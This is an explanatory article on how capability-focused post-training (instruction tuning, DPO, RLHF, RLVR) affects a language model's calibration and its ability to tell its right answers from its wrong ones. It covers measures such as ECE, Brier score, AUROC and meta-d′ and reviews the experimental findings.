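# Why capability-focused fine-tuning can leave a language model's self-knowledge unchanged or worse

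## What self-knowledge means for a language model and how it is measured

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Researchers use *self-knowledge* to mean its ability to tell which of its own answers are, or would be, correct. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) were among the early users of the term. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, they used it for a model's understanding of the limits of its knowledge. They tested 20 models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, and found that the models had some ability to recognise these limits, but people were considerably better at recognising their own.

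This ability often doesn't grow with expertise. A model can improve from 40 correct answers in 100 to 63 and still give every answer the same confidence, so a user has no better idea than before which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. The one whose confidence drops on its mistakes is much more useful, because users can see which answers are more likely to be wrong.

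Developers seldom publish figures on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but none on calibration. Most of the controlled evidence comes from researchers who retrain open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it may not apply to the strongest current systems.

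### The stages of training

Developers first train a base model, which has learned only to predict text. All later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, and is called instruction tuning when the examples pair instructions with good replies. Preference optimization moves the model toward answers that people like, or that a reward model (a second model trained to predict people's ratings) scores highly. Its two common forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

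The last relevant kind of training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

### Three ways to read confidence

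To compare a model's confidence with its accuracy, researchers first need a number for the confidence, which they usually get from one of three sources.

*Token-probability confidence* comes from the model's own arithmetic. A model assigns a probability to every token (word or word fragment) it writes, given the question and the tokens already written. If an answer has $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_T$, the probability of the whole answer is their product:

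$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T.$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives longer answers smaller products whatever their quality, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, to make long and short answers comparable. This measure is available for every answer without extra prompting, but many commercial systems don't provide it. It also depends on wording as well as content. If a correct answer has five natural phrasings, the probability is split among them.

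*Sampling consistency* avoids the problem of wording. The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and measures confidence as the share of replies that agree with the most common one. If seven replies in ten name the same city, the confidence is 0.7. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used this method and, for trivia questions, had a language model group differently worded replies that meant the same thing. The method requires many answers to every question, and it gives full confidence to a mistake that the model makes every time.

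*Verbalized confidence* is the confidence a model gives when asked, either in words ("highly likely") or as a number. It is the only one of the three measures that an ordinary user sees, and it is rather crude. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 after each answer. Each model's three most common values made up more than 78% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

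These measures can disagree about the same model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so a claim that some training "hurt calibration" means little unless we know which of the two the researchers measured. Users also notice hedging and abstention, where the model declines to answer because it does not know or because the question has no answer.

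### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model gives $N$ answers with confidence $q_i$ in answer $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model has good *calibration* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It has good *discrimination* if its right answers tend to get higher confidence than its wrong ones, whatever its average confidence. Self-knowledge, as defined above, is mostly a matter of discrimination, but calibration lets us read the model's confidence as the probability that an answer is right.

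The commonest measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

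The best possible score is zero. The score depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end, which is awkward when a model states a confidence of 90, 95 or 100 for nearly every answer.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - a_i)^2.$$

It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a score that is best in expectation when the stated probability is the true one. A line of algebra shows why. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected score is

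$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. Not every sensible-looking penalty has this property. Take the plain distance $|q - a|$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, honest reporting costs 0.42 on average and a false claim of certainty costs only 0.30, so training on that penalty would teach overconfidence. The logarithmic score, $-\log q$ for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is also proper.

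For discrimination the standard measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(q^{+} > q^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(q^{+} = q^{-}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 means the model's confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and 1 means it distinguishes them perfectly. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would not change it.

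Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer and gets 40 of 100 questions right. All its answers fall in one bin, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.40, so its ECE is 0.50. Its Brier score is $0.4 \times 0.1^2 + 0.6 \times 0.9^2 = 0.49$. Training then raises it to 63 right answers, but it still states 90% every time. Its ECE falls to 0.27 and its Brier score to about 0.31 because its accuracy is now closer to 90%. Its AUROC stays at 0.5, since it still gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Someone who saw only the ECE and Brier score would wrongly report a large improvement in the model's self-knowledge.

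The accuracies in this example are close to real ones. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with RLVR, and its accuracy on the question set HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, while the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.50.

| Model | Right in 100 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 90% every time, before training | 40 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
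| States 90% every time, after training | 63 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| States 63% every time | 63 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| States 99% when right, 98% when wrong | 63 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 |

The model that states 63% every time resembles an old example, recalled in *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023), of a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless. The model in the last row has the reverse problem. It states 99% when right and 98% when wrong, so it has perfect discrimination but terrible calibration, and its Brier score is worse than that of the model stuck at 90%. Yet it is the most valuable of the four, because anyone who noticed the pattern could treat 99% as "right" and 98% as "wrong" and never be misled. Such relabelling can't help a model with an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence carries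 no information about which answers are right.

A model can achieve an AUROC well above 0.5 without knowing much that is specific to itself. Some questions are hard for every model, so a model that recognises hard questions will predict fairly well which ones it will get wrong, even with no insight into its own gaps. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a model's estimates of difficulty were about as informative about another model's performance as about its own.

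### Separating self-knowledge from accuracy

AUROC escapes the trap in the 90% example, but it too depends on accuracy, and the reason comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception. Picture a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. Each sentence produces some internal evidence, a point on a line. Negative sentences scatter around one centre and positive ones around another, and the distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is $d'$ ("d-prime"). The observer answers according to which side of a cutoff the point falls on, and is more confident the further the point lies from the cutoff. Researchers estimate $d'$ from behaviour as

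$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where the hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the observer labels positive, the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal curve.

As the two centres move apart, mistakes happen only near the cutoff, where confidence is low, so confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more cleanly. With a neutral cutoff, an ideal observer with $d' = 1$ answers 69% of questions correctly and gets an AUROC of about 0.66. With $d' = 2$ it answers 84% correctly and gets about 0.80. The observer makes full use of its evidence when judging itself in both cases, so the AUROC rises only because the task is easier.

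To calculate *meta-d′*, researchers reverse this reasoning and work out what $d'$ an ideal observer would have needed to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual $d'$ gives the *M-ratio*, a measure of *metacognitive efficiency*, or how much of the evidence available for the answer also went into the confidence. (Metacognition means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking.) An M-ratio of 1 means that all of that evidence went into the confidence.

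*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on human data. From the hardest to the easiest condition, AUROC rose by 2.29 standard deviations on average, while the M-ratio fell by 0.18. The M-ratio therefore corrects for task difficulty, though slightly too much.

The choice of measure also changes conclusions about language models. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks and asked for a confidence rating each time. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to about 0.90, all below the ideal value of 1. AUROC closely followed $d'$ across tasks and sometimes disagreed with M-ratio. Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC when judging whether a sentence came from speech or writing than DeepSeek had when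 judging sentiment.

Most questions people ask language models do not offer two choices. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that meta-d′ has no clear meaning for open-ended questions because they involve no "positive or negative" decision from which to compute $d'$. If one computes $d'$ anyway from a table of confidence against correctness, meta-d′ comes from the same table, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. This objection seems to apply to Dai and Wang, who computed both quantities from correctness and stated confidence, and it makes their M-ratios (0.62 to 0.92) hard to interpret. It does not affect their finding that models bunch their answers on a few round numbers.

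For open-ended questions Cacioli turns to an information measure that Dayan introduced, meta-𝓘. It asks how much uncertainty about correctness disappears once one sees the confidence:

$$\text{meta-}\mathcal{I} = H(\text{correct}) - H(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence}),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits. Dayan works through one person's results on a visual task. The person was right on 855 of 998 trials, which leaves 0.593 bits of uncertainty about any one answer. On the 420 high-confidence trials 415 answers were right (0.093 bits), and on the 578 low-confidence trials 440 were (0.793 bits). The weighted average of those two is about 0.499 bits, so confidence removed about 0.094. Cacioli divides by the starting uncertainty to get a share, here about 16%. The model that states 90% every time scores 0 on this measure at any accuracy, and the one that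 states 99% or 98% scores the full 100%.

Cacioli applied the measure to the token probabilities of four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On trivia questions, the shares ranged from 15% to 30%, and a model's accuracy did not reliably predict its share. An earlier version of the paper claimed that more accurate models had less informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew that claim after finding that the automatic marking had counted long-winded correct answers as wrong. Marking errors can therefore look like differences in self-knowledge. On these data, the information measure gave the same ranking of the models as AUROC, which is simpler.

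Selecting answers by confidence was still useful in practice. Gemma-2-9B was the most accurate of the four models at 62.7%, ahead of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 58.4%. Among the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence, accuracy was 82.8% for Llama and 80.1% for Gemma.

In a comparison of one model before and after training, a fall in ECE alongside a rise in accuracy is little evidence of better self-knowledge. A rise in AUROC at unchanged accuracy is good evidence of it. If AUROC and accuracy both rise, AUROC may have risen only because the task became easier. If AUROC falls as accuracy rises, this suggests that self-knowledge got worse, but the mistakes that remain after training may instead be near misses that are harder to spot.

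### Three answers

Researchers have given three explanations for why models often learn more without learning which of their answers are likely to be correct.

One view is that self-knowledge is separate from capability and that developers must train it deliberately. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) makes this claim in its title. Steyvers and colleagues make the more cautious claim that communicating uncertainty is "trainable". When they trained GPT-4.1-mini on confidence reports, discrimination (how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones) improved while accuracy barely changed, as one would expect if the two were separate skills.

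Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, think badly calibrated statements come from "a failure to read out signals that are already present". They would therefore ask how to correct the readout rather than how to teach models to be calibrated.

The third answer is that self-knowledge improves along with reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to what they call slow thinking: trying alternatives, checking, and backing out of mistakes. They don't attribute it to higher accuracy, because the advantage also appeared on factual questions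 where accuracy was similar. In contrast, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that better metacognition is "not an automatic byproduct of better reasoning", but the study they cite for this tested only digit manipulation.

The three accounts of self-knowledge overlap. Steyvers and colleagues, who train confidence directly, also agree that models seem to carry internal signals of uncertainty. The accounts differ on what it takes to make a model express confidence accurately. If the knowledge is present but badly reported, token probabilities or internal activity should separate right answers from wrong ones even where the model's stated confidence does not, and a light correction should be enough. If self-knowledge is a separate skill, training on answers alone should leave discrimination between right and wrong answers unchanged or worse, while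 training on confidence should improve it, perhaps only for the kinds of question covered in training. If self-knowledge is a by-product of reasoning, discrimination should improve in models that learn to reason at length, even when nothing in their training rewards reporting confidence honestly.

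## Calibration before and after post-training: one model followed through three stages

Base models are often well calibrated, although they are not explicitly trained to be. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They labelled the options with letters and took the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models' confidence closely matched their accuracy on many question sets, including MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects) and even TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few example questions with answers.

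When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each multiple-choice question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, even in the largest model. An ordinary multiple-choice question only requires a model to compare a few concrete options, which is easier than judging whether any one of them is true.

They also ran a quick test on the same models after RLHF, and calibration looked very poor. Most of the damage disappeared when they raised the *temperature*, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. At temperature $T$, the probability $p_i$ of option $i$ becomes

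$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

With $T = 2.5$, probabilities of 99% and 1% for two options become 86% and 14%. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy does too. One value of $T$ worked on three question sets, which suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the models' confidence without erasing the information in it. That fits the view that self-knowledge is present but badly reported. But Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

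OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the contrast famous with two plots, one for the base model and one for the post-trained model. Using the same subset of MMLU for both, OpenAI compared the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the options A to D with how often options given that probability were correct. The base model was "highly calibrated", and the post-trained model was significantly less calibrated. The two versions were about equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tried, so a change in accuracy probably doesn't explain the difference in calibration. But OpenAI didn't disclose its training method, and the plots show only the start and the end of post-training.

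Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine recent reports on leading models and found no calibration results in any of them, so the reports offer no comparison of the same model before and after post-training. They think this neglect is partly why calibration gets worse, since developers optimize what they measure and almost nobody measures calibration.

### Confidence in a meaning

In a multiple-choice test, a single letter stands for the whole answer, but most answers can be worded in several ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of any one wording is a poor guide to how sure the model is of Paris. For this reason, Kadavath and colleagues didn't expect models to be calibrated on questions without lettered options.

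Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, got round the problem with a form of sampling consistency. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. In symbols, let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes the exact text $z$ in reply to question $x$, and let $B(z)$ be the group to which $z$ belongs. The probability of group $k$ is then

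$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x),$$

and the confidence is the largest of these values. The 50 samples give an estimate of it. Nakkiran and colleagues call a model *semantically calibrated* if this confidence matches accuracy, so that the leading answer is right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

### Why predicting text leads to calibration

During pretraining, a model's loss on each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The losses over a whole answer add up to that answer's logarithmic score. This score is proper, so a perfect predictor of text would also be calibrated about meanings. Real models are far from perfect predictors, but Nakkiran and colleagues' argument relies on a much weaker assumption.

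Suppose that on questions where a model's confidence is 70%, its leading answer is right only 60% of the time. One could improve this model without knowing any of the answers. Scale down every wording in the leading group until the group's total is 60%, and scale up everything else to fill the gap. When the leading answer is right, the penalty rises by $\log(0.7/0.6)$, or about 0.154. When it is wrong, the penalty falls by $\log(0.4/0.3)$, or about 0.288. The average change is

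$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 \approx -0.023.$$

So the miscalibrated model has left an easy reduction of its loss unused. Once the group's total reaches 60%, no further scaling helps.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove this in general. A model is perfectly semantically calibrated exactly when no rule of the form "whenever confidence is at this level, raise or lower the leading group's probability by this much" can reduce its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a small calibration error corresponds to a small possible reduction in loss.

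The next step is a conjecture that pretraining removes every such gain that is easy for the model to learn. Błasiok and colleagues proposed this idea earlier and proved a weaker, related result for slightly larger networks trained to minimize their loss. The conjecture is plausible because it requires only that training has made the simple improvements, not that the model is the best possible predictor. But nobody has proved it for real language models.

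That leaves the question of when the correction is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it can't simply turn down "Paris" as a whole. It has to adjust each token according to where that token is likely to lead. Nakkiran and colleagues work out the adjustment. The corrected probability of the next token is proportional to

$$p(\text{token}) \times \bigl[1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g\bigr],$$

where $g$ is the chance that an answer continuing from this token will end up in the leading group, and $\tau$ sets how far to raise or lower that group. Moving from 70% to 60% requires $\tau \approx -0.44$. A first token that always leads to Paris then has its weight multiplied by 0.64, and one that never does keeps its full weight. An uncommitted opening such as "The", with $g = 0.7$, has its weight multiplied by 0.75.

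To make this correction, the model needs an estimate of its overall confidence before it writes anything, and a running estimate of $g$ as it writes. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has both, the correction takes only a small addition to its computation. They don't prove that the model will learn this addition in training, so this step is also partly conjecture.

For all of this, the model only needs to predict which answer it is likely to give, not which answer is right. That should be possible for a question like the capital of France. It is much harder for a long calculation, where the model usually can't predict its result until it has done the work.

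The argument also requires the questions to resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, because much human writing repeats the misconceptions that TruthfulQA's questions target. Kadavath and colleagues got good results on that set using lettered options, which doesn't directly conflict with this expectation.

### Testing the argument

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four sets of open-ended questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). The models answered in a short phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after writing out their reasoning (a *chain of thought*). The researchers ran more than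 650 tests and measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. It made little difference whether they replied in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. But calibration improved with size in the multiple-choice tests of Kadavath and colleagues, so the effect of scale seems to depend on how researchers measure confidence.

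Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. On the competition mathematics, for example, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.03 when it answered directly, while the post-trained version's error ranged from 0.15 to 0.95 depending on the style of answer. An error of 0.95 requires a model to be almost always certain and almost always wrong. These errors partly reflect low accuracy, since an overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its share of wrong answers. Apart from that limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration among the overconfident models.

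These results measure calibration. They don't directly measure discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that had 40% confidence on every question and got 40% of them right would pass the test without discriminating at all. If a calibrated model's confidence varies between questions, it must discriminate to some degree, but the calibration error doesn't show how well. The tests also score short final answers, and *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) leaves open whether semantic calibration extends to long scientific answers with many dependent steps.

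#### The Mistral-7B models

Finding which stage of training worsened a model's calibration requires testing it after each stage, not only before and after post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions (zephyr-7b-sft-full), and a version after the same kind of fine-tuning followed by DPO (zephyr-7b-dpo-full). The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were both better calibrated.

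The loss functions may explain this difference. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the pressure toward calibration continues, at least on text like the fine-tuning examples. DPO trains on pairs of answers, and its loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one. The loss never favours matching an answer's probability to its chance of being right. This explains how DPO could break calibration but doesn't show that it must, and Nakkiran and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They tested only one such sequence of models, so another dataset or a gentler DPO run might give a different result.

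#### Reasoning before answering

Even base models became miscalibrated on mathematics questions when they reasoned before answering. The calibration error of Qwen3-14B's base model rose from 0.02–0.03 to 0.20. The same models were calibrated on the same questions when they answered immediately, so the mathematics itself did not cause the miscalibration.

Surprisingly, the base models became underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of thought reach the right answer and the other 20 go wrong in various ways. The most common answer is right, but it makes up only 60% of the samples. This happened on question after question in GSM8K, so the most common answer was nearly always right while confidence stayed well below 100%. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problems.

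To test the proposed cause more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using a technique called *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) that leaves the original weights unchanged. They trained the added weights to produce, straight from the question, the same spread of final answers that the original model would give. For chain-of-thought answers, this meant predicting the result without writing out the reasoning. The original model was well calibrated where this prediction was accurate and poorly calibrated where it was not, which was mostly in the chain-of-thought tests. With 15 points from one question set, this is only a correlation, but it fits the proposed cause, and the accuracy of the prediction can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

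This seems to conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models express better-calibrated confidence. Yoon and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in words after they finished reasoning, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among separate attempts. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) shows that after reinforcement learning, a model's confidence before it started reasoning was a weak guide to whether it would solve the problem, but its confidence in a completed chain of thought was the most useful signal from any of the training methods compared. So reasoning can improve a model's judgement of a finished answer while making its initial confidence less reliable.

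### Which stage does the harm?

An earlier experiment had nearly the opposite result to the Mistral comparison. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attributed the damage to calibration to instruction tuning and found that RLHF did little further harm.

They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one of two instruction sets, Alpaca or OpenAssistant. Alpaca consists of 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers, from which they took 11,000 examples. The three tests were predicting a word in ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. In each test, they measured confidence as the probability of a single token.

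Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse while accuracy stayed about the same. Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca worsened calibration the most. Fine-tuning on OpenAssistant worsened it less, perhaps because the examples are more varied. On MMLU, OpenAssistant even improved calibration during the first pass through the data, then worsened it in later passes. When Zhu and colleagues used LoRA instead of adjusting all the weights, additional passes made calibration only slightly worse.

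The RLHF stage trained the Alpaca-tuned model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. GPT-4 had ranked the answers used to train the reward model, so the preferences were not directly human. Three passes of this training caused no significant increase in calibration error.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Nakkiran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-7B | Mistral-7B |
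| Preference method | PPO with LoRA | DPO |
| Tasks | Continuing text, naming entities, multiple choice | Open-ended trivia, facts and mathematics |
| Confidence | Probability of one token | Share of 50 sampled answers with the same meaning |
| Stage with the larger harm | Instruction tuning | DPO |

Part of the conflict probably comes from the confidence measures. Instruction tuning teaches a model to write like an assistant, which can make it worse at predicting the next word in ordinary web text even if it is equally sure of its facts. Under a single-token measure, that shows up as miscalibration. Grouping answers by meaning removes most of this effect. But the change in writing style can't be the whole explanation, since Zhu and colleagues also found worse calibration on MMLU, where an answer is a single letter with no alternative wording.

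Their RLHF result is also weaker than it looks. The reinforcement learning began with a model that instruction tuning had already miscalibrated, so the result shows only that PPO added little to the existing damage. They used LoRA for the PPO stage, having found that it limits the harm from instruction tuning. DPO in the Mistral comparison adjusted all of the model's weights, and PPO might have done more damage to LLaMA-7B if it had done the same.

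The harm from instruction tuning can be reconciled with Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, because their argument depends on loss for *new* text. A model that goes through a small dataset several times can keep reducing its loss on the training examples while its loss on other text rises. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of some image classifiers to developers' frequent practice of training them after the loss on new images has started to rise. Repeated passes over Alpaca may have had the same effect on LLaMA-7B, which would explain why calibration worsened with each pass and why the first pass over OpenAssistant could even help on MMLU. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and familiar facts in the fine-tuning data can also cause overconfidence.

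In a later comparison, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with SFT, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, another form of reinforcement learning). SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while the other two methods made calibration worse. This supports the view that the loss function matters more than further training itself. However, the DPO setup was unusual. On the trivia and school mathematics questions, the rejected answer was an empty string, so the model learned to prefer the correct answer to a blank one and was never shown a plausible wrong answer. The starting model had also already been post-trained, and the SFT stage taught it specific tasks rather than general instruction following.

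Some of the disagreement is over terminology, because the "instruction-tuned" models that companies release have often gone through preference optimization or reinforcement learning as well as SFT. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than base models, which is evidence that post-training as a whole harms calibration, not that SFT in particular does. The gap remained with and without the chat format, so the format doesn't cause it. The format does affect confidence, though. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. The base models that Kadavath and colleagues studied had no explicit way to distinguish the two.

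We also have little reason to expect the same stage to do the most harm in every model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrowed the range of likely continuations when OLMo-2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced the range by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% against 14.9% for SFT. In a separate comparison, DPO and PPO narrowed the range by nearly the same amount after SFT, so the choice between them is less likely to explain the conflict. Narrower output does not necessarily mean worse calibration, since a model that drops only its wrong answers also becomes more accurate. But when post-training concentrates probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, the model becomes overconfident, and reward models that favour confident answers can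 add to the problem.

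## Fine-tuning on facts the model already knows

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, yet it often leaves a model overconfident. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, trace part of this overconfidence to training on questions the model could already answer. In their experiments, training on questions it couldn't answer improved its calibration. Large models have already learned much of what a typical fine-tuning dataset contains, so developers can rarely avoid familiar examples.

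### Separating known facts from unknown ones

Wang and colleagues first tested what each model knew using SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), a method from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The researcher asks the model each question after ten different prompts, each containing four example questions with answers. Each prompt yields one *greedy* answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. The researcher then uses the resulting 170 answers to place the question in one of four categories.

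| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not considered |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not considered |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right |

Wang and colleagues kept only the two extremes, using HighlyKnown questions as known data and Unknown questions as unknown data.

### Six mixtures of known and unknown

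The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about elementary science. The six training sets were the same size but had different ratios of unknown to known examples: 5:0, 4:1, 3:2, 2:3, 1:4 and 0:5. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. They then tested the model on new OpenBookQA questions and on two other datasets, ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) and MathQA (math problems).

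Calibration got worse as the share of known examples grew, both on OpenBookQA and on the two outside datasets. Even the step from 5:0 to 4:1 worsened it somewhat. Accuracy followed no regular pattern across the mixtures, so it can't easily explain the trend in calibration.

The trend also appeared in Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and in Llama3-8B when Wang and colleagues trained it on MathQA or medical questions. It held whether they used LoRA or adjusted all the weights. However, every model had already been instruction-tuned, so they were testing a further round of fine-tuning rather than the first fine-tuning of a base model.

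Known examples also seem to have made the model worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. After training on known facts alone, Llama3-8B's average confidence was above 85% on both its right and its wrong answers. After 600 training steps, its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown facts. A comparison at equal accuracy would be stronger evidence.

### Why confidence keeps rising

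During training on known facts, accuracy on the OpenBookQA test questions levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. Accuracy and confidence rose together during training on unknown facts.

As in pretraining, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is now the probability of the correct answer. Suppose the model already gives that answer a probability of 70%, for a loss of 0.36. The model gets the question right, because the correct answer is already the most probable option. Training still pushes the probability higher, because raising it to 99% cuts the loss to 0.01. This makes the model more confident without changing any of its answers.

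Because $-\log p$ is a proper score, training on it leads to calibrated probabilities, but only for questions like those in training. The model by definition already answers HighlyKnown questions correctly, so 100% confidence gives the lowest loss on them. In effect, the model learns that its top answer is always correct, which isn't true of new questions. Suppose the model has 70% confidence on each of 100 new two-choice questions and gets 70 right. Its average loss is 0.61. If training on known facts raises its confidence to 99% without changing its answers, its average loss on these questions rises to 1.39, even though its training loss has fallen almost to zero.

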